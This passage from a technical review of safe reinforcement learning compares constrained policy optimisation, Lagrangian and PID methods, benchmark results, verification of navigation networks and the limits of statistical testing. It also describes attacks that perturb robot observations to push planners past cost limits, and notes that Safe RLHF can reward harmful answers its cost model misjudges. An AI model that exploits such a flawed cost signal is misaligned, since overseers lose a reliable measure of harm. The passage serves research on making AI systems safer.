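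The theorem also covers only the exact solution of the problem in steps 2 and 3. In practice, the algorithm uses the simplified problem and estimates from a finite number of runs, and its line search checks those same estimates. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge these errors and add a safety margin to compensate. A small network predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO treats this probability as an additional cost, so the robot incurs a cost for approaching an unsafe state as well as for entering one.

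### Robots in circles and among bombs

The experiments used three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay inside a much narrower strip. In the Gather task, the robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The limit for the point mass was an average of one bomb every 10 runs.

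CPO kept the average cost close to the budget in every task, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass tasks, which the paper calls simpler. Most of these comparisons measured the cost with the safety margin included. Without the margin, CPO still nearly met the constraint.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region but adjusted its multiplier gradually. The Lagrangian method usually met the constraint by the end of training but not throughout. In the ant's Circle task, costs were acceptable until the ant learned to run, at about the 350th update, then rose sharply because the multiplier could not adjust quickly enough. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept the point mass within its cost limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

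A fixed penalty was even harder to choose. With a penalty of 1, the ant maximised reward but incurred huge costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. These results are good evidence for recalculating the penalty at each update, at least in tasks of this size. The networks had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units.

Wen, Duan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper Sun and Shoukry list in the same family, adapted the idea to autonomous vehicles. Their algorithm, Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization, trains three networks: one for the policy, one to predict reward and one to predict risk. The constraint limits the predicted risk, and a trust region limits each update. Several learners explore different parts of the state space at the same time, which speeds up training and helps the algorithm find policies that satisfy the constraint. Wen and colleagues tested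 it on two simulated driving tasks and reported that it learned quickly while remaining safe. This is encouraging evidence about the simulated traffic, but the risk constraint is only as good as the network that predicts the risk. (Their abbreviation, PCPO, also belongs to a different algorithm, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, which appears more often in benchmarks. It first takes the best step for reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest one that meets the cost constraint.)

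### Why Lagrangian costs overshoot

A Lagrangian method alternates between improving the policy with the current weight on cost, the multiplier $\lambda$, and changing $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess cost, as in the earlier update for the two roads. The multiplier therefore accumulates past violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identified this as *integral control*, a standard engineering technique for holding a quantity at a target. Integral control reacts late because a large error has to persist for a while before its sum becomes large, and it stops late because the sum stays high after the error has gone.

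A simple model reproduces the problem. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost rises by 10 at each update when the multiplier is 0, stays level when it is 1 and falls by 10 when it is 2. After each update, the ordinary method adds 0.02 times the excess cost to the multiplier. A second method also adds a temporary amount equal to 0.05 times the current excess.

| Update | Cost, ordinary method | Multiplier | Cost with the temporary term | Multiplier |
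|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 47.4 | 1.01 | 36.9 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 24.6 | 2.00 | 26.0 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 24.1 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 24.8 | 0.99 |

With the ordinary method, the multiplier first reaches the right value of 1 when the cost is already 22 above the budget. By the time the cost has come down, the multiplier is twice what it should be, so the cost keeps falling. The cycle then repeats. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle delay between cost and multiplier in real training.

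The temporary term is proportional control, the P in PID. The I stands for integral control, and the D stands for derivative control, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. If the cost is rising quickly, the derivative term can raise the multiplier before the planner exceeds its cost limit.

Stooke and colleagues explain the damping with an equation for how the parameters $x$ move when the updates are very small. They use $g(x)$ for the excess cost, $\nabla g$ for its gradient and $\alpha$ for the learning rate of the multiplier:

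$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0.$$

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. Proportional control with strength $\beta$ changes the friction to $A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$. The added matrix can never reduce the friction, and the policy still settles at the same solutions. Derivative control needs more care because it can weaken the friction and may cause instability.

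In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Its costs oscillated throughout training with the ordinary method, but PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. Stooke and colleagues report that their method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym and was less sensitive to its settings. However, PID control reacts to measured costs, so it cannot prevent a violation that comes without warning. It also has three gains to tune instead of one.

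### Safety Gym and the case against complexity

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in that paper's comparison. Achiam was also first author on the CPO paper, so a careless implementation of CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

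The result changed the case for CPO, which had looked attractive because it recalculates the multiplier at each update instead of adjusting it gradually. But CPO's prediction of how an update will change the cost depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which can be hard to get. "Constrained Policy Optimization", the paper that introduced the method, reports that in its larger environments one standard way of estimating the cost advantages greatly exaggerated the gradient and led to unsafe steps. A different setting had to be chosen by trial and error. A Lagrangian method also needs gradient estimates, but it can correct a persistent error through its multiplier.

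### Newer ways to return to the budget

Several methods from 2026 try to correct violations faster without CPO's expensive calculations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary multiplier and add a second correction whenever the cost is over budget. Let $g$ be the excess cost and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If cost were exactly linear, the smallest change that removes the excess would be

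$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

CSPO is designed to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess $g$, because the estimates are noisy. In effect, it raises the multiplier from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \alpha g/\|\nabla g\|^2$. With an excess of 10 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the multiplier rises by 3 if the gradient has length 1, but by only 0.12 if it has length 5. The smaller increase avoids an overcorrection when cost responds strongly to a change in the parameters.

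The extra term vanishes once the planner is within its budget, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem. However, it gives poor gradients when costs are sparse or sudden, such as a collision that occurs once in thousands of steps. The best value of $\alpha$ also differs between tasks, and Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for walking robots and 0.3 for navigation.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) corrects individual actions during training. If a network predicts that the planner's action will lead to too much cost, the method tries small random changes to that action. It picks one that lowers the predicted excess while staying close to the original, and trains the planner towards it. The strength of this guidance is set by a second multiplier, which, unlike the ordinary one, does not fall when the planner returns to safety. The guidance therefore resumes at full strength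 if the planner crosses the limit again. The robot always carries out the planner's original action, so the method affects what the planner learns but does not block dangerous actions.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces expected cost with a measure of future danger between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the measure is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 100 steps away gives 0.37, and a violation on the next step gives 0.99. If no violation occurs, the measure is zero. Unlike a budget on cost, the measure gives a warning before the planner reaches an unsafe state.

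One policy update handles conflicts between reward and risk by removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Suppose the direction that raises reward fastest is $(1,0)$ and the direction that lowers risk fastest is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the opposing parts leaves $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. Their sum, $(0.64, 1.28)$, raises reward and lowers risk at the same rate.

Hao and colleagues prove that such a step improves both quantities if the gradients are exact, the functions are smooth and the step is small enough. This guarantee is more useful than CPO's bound because it gives a direction of improvement, but training has only estimated gradients. Hao and colleagues also bound the number of updates needed to bring the risk close to its minimum, which may be above zero. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, the trained planner satisfied the constraints from every state tested,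 and its performance was on average 1.05% short of the calculated optimum. Emergency braking is a favourable test because its dynamics are simple enough for the optimum to be calculated.

### Costs on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is the current standard benchmark for these algorithms. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while staying out of unsafe areas. In its locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward but incurs costs for going too fast. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, a planner can satisfy the constraint while being unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average.

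Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks. They trained each method five times per task for 10 million steps, with a different random seed each time. The table shows the results for six methods.

| Method | How it enforces the limit | Tasks over the limit, out of 9 | Highest cost on any task | Return on PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Multiplier with a scaled correction | 0 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
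| EPO | Adaptive penalty | 1 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| C-TRPO | Trust region shaped by the constraint | 3 | 34.8 | 19.3 |
| PPO-Lag | Ordinary multiplier | 4 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CPPO-PID | PID-controlled multiplier | 4 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| IPO | Barrier that rises near the limit | 8 | 34.7 | 23.4 |

CPO exceeded the limit in three of the four navigation tasks, with costs between 26.9 and 33.3, and was at 25.0 in the fourth. Some excesses in the table are tiny, such as PID control's 0.1 in PointGoal and 0.3 in the ant task. PID control's greater problem was its low return, which was less than a third of CSPO's in PointGoal. This counts against the idea that damping the multiplier is enough, although different PID settings might do better.

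CSPO has the best overall record here, but a competing method, FOCOPS, earned a higher return in the HalfCheetah task: 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, compared with 2,008 for CSPO. The comparison also favours all of the methods by averaging costs with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values. This suits comparisons of typical performance, but the highest costs matter most for safety. Even an ordinary average can hide a bad training run, since four trained planners with a cost of 15 and one with a cost of 60 would average 24 and pass.

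Violations during training were common. Belouadah and colleagues divided training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps and counted an epoch as a violation if its average cost exceeded the limit. In PointGoal, CSPO had 66 violations on average, compared with 112 for the ordinary multiplier and 144 for PID control. CSPO took about three epochs to get back under the limit, and the ordinary multiplier took about seven. Even three epochs, or about 60,000 steps, would be far too long if each unsafe step could injure someone. In PointButton, CSPO had more violations than the ordinary multiplier, with 104 compared with 83.

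Liu and colleagues tested the trained planners on eight tasks. They again used five seeds per task for each method, and tested each trained planner in 100 runs. SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms that reuse old experience, and CUP projects the policy back towards the budget.

| Method | Tasks with a mean cost over 25, out of 8 | Highest mean cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with an ordinary multiplier | 4 | 195.3 |
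| TD3 with an ordinary multiplier | 3 | 72.9 |
| SAC with PID control | 3 | 34.1 |
| TD3 with PID control | 2 | 32.4 |
| CPO | 6 | 61.1 |
| CUP | 2 | 119.4 |
| SAC with SGPC | 0 | 14.4 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 0 | 15.6 |

PID control reduced the worst excesses in this study, consistent with Stooke and colleagues' account. The comparison is less fair to CPO and CUP, which learn only from fresh experience. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these two methods may need more than the 1 to 3 million steps that all the methods were given. CPO's average cost in the ant task was 35.2 in this study but 19.6 after 10 million steps in Belouadah and colleagues' study.

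The SGPC planners did well on average but still had some high-cost runs. In CarGoal, the SAC version had a mean cost of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 18.5. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures mean that at least one value was above 39. SGPC also gave up some reward in certain tasks. In CarGoal, it earned a reward of 31.8, while SAC with PID control earned 34.8 with a cost of 23.1, just within the limit.

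The gap widened at lower cost limits. With a limit of 5, the mean cost of TD3 with an ordinary multiplier reached 390 in the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. Both SGPC versions kept their mean costs at 3.0 or less in all four tasks tested at this limit. This is good evidence that SGPC suits low cost limits in simulation, but the method relies on a learned prediction of cost, which would be harder to train if violations were rare.

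### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers have also applied constrained learning to *vision-language-action* models, which are far larger than the models in Safety-Gymnasium and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Gao and colleagues point out that such a model can draw on broad visual and linguistic knowledge, but recognising a cup is not enough to determine how to grip it. An instruction such as "fetch the cup" also does not list everything the robot should avoid breaking on the way.

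*SafeVLA* (2025) fine-tunes such a model with a Lagrangian method. The robot has to find and fetch objects in simulated homes. The reward measures task success, and the cost measures unsafe events such as collisions and disturbance of objects the robot should leave alone. The paper reports 84% less cumulative cost than the strongest earlier method, with a slightly higher success rate.

This shows that a cost constraint can be useful for large pretrained models as well as small networks. The robot became safer without succeeding less often, which suggests that its earlier training had left much avoidable harm. But the simulator can count only the events its designers programmed it to detect. A robot that places a hot pan on a plastic tray would incur no cost if the designers had not included heat.

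### Language models with a cost for harm

A language model is a learned planner in a looser sense. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. Developers often train such models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. If one score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, the people comparing answers must decide how to trade one off against the other. For example, if someone asks for help with a burglary, a detailed answer may be both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

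*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness. People compare answers once on each, and also label each answer as harmful or not. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels train a cost model, which is trained to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Training then maximises the average reward while a Lagrange multiplier pushes the average cost below a limit.

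Three rounds of Safe RLHF training reduced the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from 53% to about 2.5% on the paper's evaluation prompts. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. These results support using separate scores for reward and harm.

However, the negative costs make the constraint looser than in an ordinary CMDP, because harmless answers can cancel harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 have an average of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is seriously harmful. The cost model can also score a harmful answer as harmless, and training then rewards that answer. People therefore still have to check the answers themselves, because a low average cost only reflects the cost model's scores.

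## Why these methods do not prove a trained planner safe

Sun and Shoukry give no argument for their claim that the three families fail to provide provable safety guarantees for the trained controller. The theorems and experiments covered so far suggest one:

1. A safety guarantee for a learned planner has to concern the network that actually goes into use.
2. The theorems behind the three families concern something else: an optimal policy, an expected value, or a function that satisfies stated assumptions.
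3. Training does not establish that the network attains the optimum or the expected value, because the optimisation is non-convex and the algorithm estimates values from samples.
4. The training data do not establish the assumptions.
5. In use, the planner reaches states that it did not reach in training.

Training a planner with one of these methods therefore does not, by itself, prove the planner safe, although the planner may well be safe.

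The premises do not apply equally to every method:

| Method | What its theorems concern | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and penalties | The optimal policy | Applies | Applies in part | Applies if the dynamics change |
| SafeOpt and similar searches | The inputs tried during the search | Does not apply | Applies | Applies if the unknown function changes |
| Robust regression | The error along planned trajectories | Applies to the fitted model | Applies | Applies far from the data |
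| Lipschitz training | The network's own weights | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Constrained policy optimisation | The optimal policy and its expected cost | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Lipschitz training is an exception to premise 2, because its certificate covers the deployed network for every input. But the certificate limits only how sensitive the network's output is to changes in its input. A planner can have low sensitivity and still be unsafe, like the earlier one that always commands full speed.

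### Local optima and rare collisions

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy even though a very different policy would be better. Nobody can rule this out in advance for a non-convex problem.

Suppose a delivery robot can pass a parked lorry on either side. Passing on the left earns a reward of 10 but ends in a collision with oncoming traffic 1 time in 1,000. Passing on the right earns 8 and is safe. With a penalty of 100,000 per collision, passing on the left earns −90 on average, so the optimal policy is to pass on the right. But if the robot has already learned to go left, every small change of course to the right brings it closer to the lorry. A larger penalty does not help, because it also applies to hitting the lorry.

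Sampling adds a separate problem. If the algorithm updates the policy after every batch of 100 trips, about 90% of batches will contain no collision on the left. In those batches, the left appears to be worth 10, so it looks better than the right.

In their PROSH paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reach the same conclusion about constrained methods. Lagrangian algorithms can converge towards a safe policy but offer no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the final policy. Trust-region methods such as CPO do not guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. CPO bounds the excess cost, but at typical settings the bound permits more cost than the planner could incur.

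### 780 navigation policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, measured how often successfully trained networks retain dangerous behaviour. They trained small networks to drive a Turtlebot 3, an inexpensive research robot, to a target without a map. Each network receives seven laser distance readings and the target's direction and distance, then chooses to move forward, turn left or turn right.

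At each step, the robot received a reward of 3 times its progress towards the target, minus 0.001. It also received 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. The progress term is potential-based shaping (exactly so if there is no discounting) and the collision term is a penalty, so the experiment tests the first family of methods, reward shaping.

Amir and colleagues kept 780 networks that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs, 260 from each of three standard algorithms. They then used a verification program, Marabou, to search for sensor readings at which the robot would drive into an obstacle it had detected and could have turned away from. They also searched for cases where the robot would turn endlessly on the spot. For each query, Marabou either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

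| Algorithm | Networks with a collision counterexample, out of 260 | Networks that can turn left and right forever, out of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 236 | 214 |

Of the 780 networks, 752 had at least one collision counterexample, and 778 failed at least one of the six checks. Trials on a real robot confirmed that the rejected networks behaved badly.

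The failures support premise 3, because driving into a visible obstacle was almost certainly far from optimal. With a discount factor of 0.99, turning on the spot forever would bring a total penalty of only 0.1, compared with 1 for a collision, so a small collision penalty is unlikely to explain the failures.

With a success rate of 96%, some failures were to be expected, and a counterexample shows only that a bad input exists, not how often the robot will meet it. But the success rates gave no reason to prefer the two networks that passed over the 778 that failed. A search that follows the network's gradients could not have adequately replaced verification either, since it found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations.

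The study also supports premise 1. Each training run produced five networks, saved at different stages. Sometimes an earlier network was free of endless turning in one direction but a later one from the same run was not. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. An engineer who continues training a network after checking it must therefore check it again.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

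Many of the theorems' assumptions cover every speed, state or input. A finite set of measurements can refute such an assumption but cannot confirm it. Fiedler and colleagues argue that no number of flights can therefore establish an upper limit on an RKHS norm. The penalty theorems assume determinism, which measurements cannot confirm either. If a robot brakes 500 times with the same result, the data are still compatible with brakes that fail 0.6% of the time.

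Engineers sometimes use an estimate in place of an assumption they cannot check. The robust-regression experiments, for example, used a multiple of the predicted standard deviation instead of the proven bound. Könighofer and colleagues warn that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are still unreliable, since perfect estimates would require infinite data. The estimated uncertainty can also be low for an unfamiliar input, and a planner that relies on it will then not detect the danger.

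PROSH does not need a model of the world, but it relies on a *cost critic*, a network that predicts future cost. It gives the planner a running budget for expected cost and mixes in the action it estimates to be safest whenever the proposed actions would exceed that budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on the expected cost during training, but the limit depends on the critic's largest error over all states and actions, which a test of average accuracy could easily miss.

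### States that training did not reach

A planner's actions affect which states it meets next. Suppose a car never strayed more than 30 centimetres from the centre of its lane during training, but now drifts 1 centimetre further out at every step. After 30 steps it enters states it did not meet in training, and it may steer worse there. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that small errors can accumulate in this way even if the policy is robust to disturbances at every step. The collision checks that the two Turtlebot networks passed covered one step at a time, so they do not prove either network safe for a whole run.

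In principle, theory could prove a bound on how much worse a network performs on unfamiliar inputs. But *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes the existing bounds for deep networks as largely trivial, meaning they rule out almost nothing.

### Small errors in what the planner observes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested constrained planners on false observations. They trained simulated robots with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier until the robots incurred almost no cost. An attacker could then add a small error to each number the planner observed at every step, without touching the robot itself.

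One attack chooses the false observation that leads the planner to take the action with the highest predicted cost. The other maximises predicted *reward*. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a boundary. The Circle tasks resemble the one in the CPO experiments. These are the average costs per run:

| Task | No attack | Attack that maximises cost | Attack that maximises reward |
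|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

In Car-Run, both attacks also raised the reward, from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing unusually well.

Maximising reward is an effective attack because it can push a planner over its cost budget. Liu and colleagues consider problems in which some policy outside the budget earns more than the best policy within it. If an attack raises the reward above that of the best permitted policy, the resulting behaviour must exceed the budget, because no permitted policy earns that much.

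They also prove that in such problems the optimal policy uses the whole budget. If it did not, the planner could toss a biased coin at the start of each run and sometimes follow the more rewarding policy that uses more of the budget. By doing this rarely enough, it would earn more reward and stay within the budget, so the original policy would not be optimal. Perfect training therefore leaves no safety margin. In the two-road example, the best policy averages exactly the permitted 0.0005 collisions a trip, so any error that adds collisions breaks the limit.

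Liu and colleagues do give a bound on the cost under attack:

$$J_C \le d + 2L\epsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the budget, $\epsilon$ is the size of the observation error, $C$ is the largest cost per step, and $p$ is the largest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. $L$ limits how fast the planner's action probabilities change with the observation. If $L$, $C$ and $p$ are all 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the permitted excess is 20,800, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100. The bound is therefore valid but too loose to be useful at realistic settings, much like the one for CPO. To reduce the excess to 1, $L\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.00005.

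These attacks are far worse than ordinary sensor noise, since the attacker needs the planner's networks and control over all its observations. An older attack, adapted to act only in risky states, raised the cost in Car-Run to just 3.7. The experiments show that a planner whose measured cost is near zero can commit constant violations when its observations differ only slightly from the true ones, but they do not show that a dusty sensor would cause 184 violations.

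Later work has reproduced the weakness with less help for the attacker. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has only 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. The attacker uses these to learn what distinguishes safe states and how actions change the state, and to train a substitute for the unknown planner. It then designs false observations that mislead the substitute and feeds them to the real planner. This attack raised the cost more than any other attack with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the planner's own reward and cost critics.

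*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the finding to groups of agents, such as robots, including groups trained with a multi-agent version of CPO. Attacks guided by predicted cost were often the most damaging. In one set of tests, the reward showed no clear trend as the attacks grew stronger.

The evidence on defences is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained planners under attack, which in Car-Run cut the average cost under either attack to 0.04 or less but lost about a tenth of the reward. Another defence, penalising the planner for responding differently to slightly altered observations, did not keep most of their robots safe. Fan and colleagues found that this penalty reduced the cost under their attack, while training under attack gave inconsistent protection. A defence that works against one attacker may not work against another, so these results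 do not guarantee safety.

### SafeOpt does have a proof

SafeOpt's theorem is a proof of safety by any normal standard, provided its assumptions hold. Sun and Shoukry's claim is therefore too broad if it means that no method in the three families has a safety theorem.

The theorem does not extend to a neural planner trained after the search. But if the deployed controller is the one SafeOpt tuned, the guarantee depends only on whether the theorem's assumptions hold. An engineer who could derive those assumptions from physics would have a guarantee for the controller under the conditions of the trials. The argument above would not apply to that controller, although it would have only a few adjustable parameters instead of a network's thousands.

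### A large penalty and a nearly optimal network

When the collision penalty is above a finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe. A defender of penalties could add that the network only has to be nearly optimal, because a nearly optimal policy has very few collisions if the penalty is large enough.

This is a good argument. Take the fast and slow roads with a penalty of 100,000. A planner that takes the fast road with probability $q$ has an expected return of

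$$8 + 2q - 100q = 8 - 98q.$$

The optimum is 8. If someone could prove that a trained planner's expected return was at least 7, then $q$ would be at most 1/98, and the planner's collision rate would be at most one in 98,000 trips. Doubling the penalty would roughly halve this limit.

Establishing that the return is at least 7 is difficult. Non-convex training provides no proof of this, so the engineer would have to measure the return in trials. One collision in 100,000 trips lowers the average return by 1. Ruling out a loss of that size takes about 300,000 trips without a collision, and twice as many if the penalty doubles. With a larger penalty, the same return implies a lower collision rate, but verifying that return takes proportionally more trips, so the engineer might as well test the collision rate directly. Near-optimality can't be assumed either, since Saunders and colleagues' Atari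 agents kept causing catastrophes under a penalty that no later reward could offset.

### Every proof has assumptions

No proof about a physical system is unconditional. Even Sun and Shoukry's own method assumes a mathematical model of the vehicle. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the three families just because their theorems have assumptions. The useful comparison is how far somebody can check each one:

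| Assumption | Where it matters | How far engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The RKHS norm is below a known limit | SafeOpt, SOOPER | Data can refute it but not confirm it |
| The slope and the measurement error have known limits | LoSBO | Sometimes possible from physics and sensor specifications |
| A violation follows within $H$ steps once it is unavoidable | Penalties | Often possible, for example from stopping distances |
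| The network is close to the optimal policy | Penalties, constrained optimisation | No general method for neural networks |
| The cost critic is accurate in every state | PROSH | Tests measure errors only where somebody looks |
| The network's output is acceptable for every input in a stated range | Verification | A computer can check it exactly if the network is small enough |
| The model of the vehicle is accurate | Sun and Shoukry's method | Engineers can measure the vehicle, within limits |

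An assumption about the network's weights is the easiest to check in principle, because the engineer has the complete network on a computer. An assumption about a vehicle requires measurements, but the engineer can usually tell from physics which ones matter. An RKHS norm is much harder to assess because it summarises an unknown function over its whole domain. Two theorems that both rest on assumptions can therefore justify very different levels of confidence.

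### How much testing would be enough?

An operator may not need a theorem if the planner has passed enough tests. By the formula given earlier, if the planner completes $n$ independent trips without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about $3/n$. This bound is the rate $p$ at which the chance of $n$ clean trips, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5%. Showing that collisions occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 trips therefore takes about 6,000 collision-free trips. If one collision occurs, the operator needs about 9,500 trips in total.

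A planner has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true collision rate is 1 in 4,000 trips, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 6,000 trips without a collision. At 1 in 20,000, the chance is 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the operator chose the planner before the test. Suppose a team tests 20 networks that each have a true rate of exactly 1 in 2,000, and then uses whichever one passes. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team would need to test its choice again on new trips.

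Statistical testing may be enough for an operator who can accept a small collision rate. It avoids premises 3 and 4 because it measures the trained network directly, without relying on an optimum or a norm. It does not avoid premise 5, because the bound does not carry over to changed conditions and the test count must restart after any retraining.

### A fleet with a strong record

Driverless taxis show how convincing such evidence can become. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions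 de miles* puts the latter reduction at 55 crashes. This implies about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. The 95% upper bound for 3 observed crashes is about 8, far below 58, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of US car insurers, supports the overall finding. The study covered about 50 million earlier driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the robotaxis' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, Clubic reports.

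Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes motorways, covers areas with almost no snow and does not account for the time of day. Some critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing new cars with many sensors to the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The figures describe the whole vehicle and its operation, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from a learned planner, let alone from a particular training method.

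This is strong evidence that the fleet causes less harm than human drivers where it operates, but its vehicles still collide. Infobae reports 797 crashes in six months of federal records, which count any physical contact, including crashes that other road users cause. Most Waymo crashes cause no injury. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. By the formula above, showing a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which is further than the fleet had driven.

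In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its vehicles handle construction sites. Tucson.com's article *Data* reports that federal records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to motorway construction. The pause was still sensible, because millions of safe miles on city streets provide little evidence of how safely the vehicles drive on a motorway with lanes closed for roadworks.

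## What a proof of safety needs in addition

A record of safe miles can justify confidence in a planner, but a proof of safety has to cover every state the planner can reach. This requires some knowledge of how the vehicle or robot moves, which engineers can use to restrict the network during training, verify it afterwards, or check its actions while it runs.

| Approach | What engineers must know | What they can prove | Main cost |
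|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the network during training | A model of the dynamics, with limits on its error | Every permitted network avoids the obstacles | Computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Verify the trained network | The same model, except for properties of a single decision | This particular network keeps the property | A new check after any retraining, with possibly no answer |
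| Check actions at run time | A model or data with error limits, and usually a reliable backup controller | The network and its safeguard together are safe | Computation at every step, and interrupted tasks |

### Restricting the network during training

Sun and Shoukry's method relies on the structure of ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its command is $u = Kx + b$, where $x$ is the state. Training can change the regions and the values of $K$ and $b$, but not this form. Considering every permitted value of $K$ and $b$ therefore covers every possible ReLU network.

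The method has five steps:

1. Divide the states into boxes, and the possible values of $K$ and $b$ into groups.
2. For each box and group, compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later.
3. Mark a box as unsafe if every group could lead from it to an obstacle or to a box already marked unsafe. Repeat until no new boxes qualify.
4. For each remaining box, choose a group that cannot lead to an unsafe box, and train a small network for that box.
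5. Adjust each network's weights so that its $K$ and $b$ lie in the chosen group, then join the small networks into one.

Suppose a boat is drifting towards a weir 4 metres downstream. At each step the current carries it 0.5 metres, or 2 metres once it is within a metre of the weir. The engine can add between 0.5 and 1 metre of movement, forwards or in reverse. For simplicity, let the command be constant within each section of the river, so that $K = 0$.

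| Boat's position | After reversing | After going forwards | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m | −0.5 to 1 m | 1 to 2.5 m | Both |
| 1–2 m | 0.5 to 2 m | 2 to 3.5 m | Reverse |
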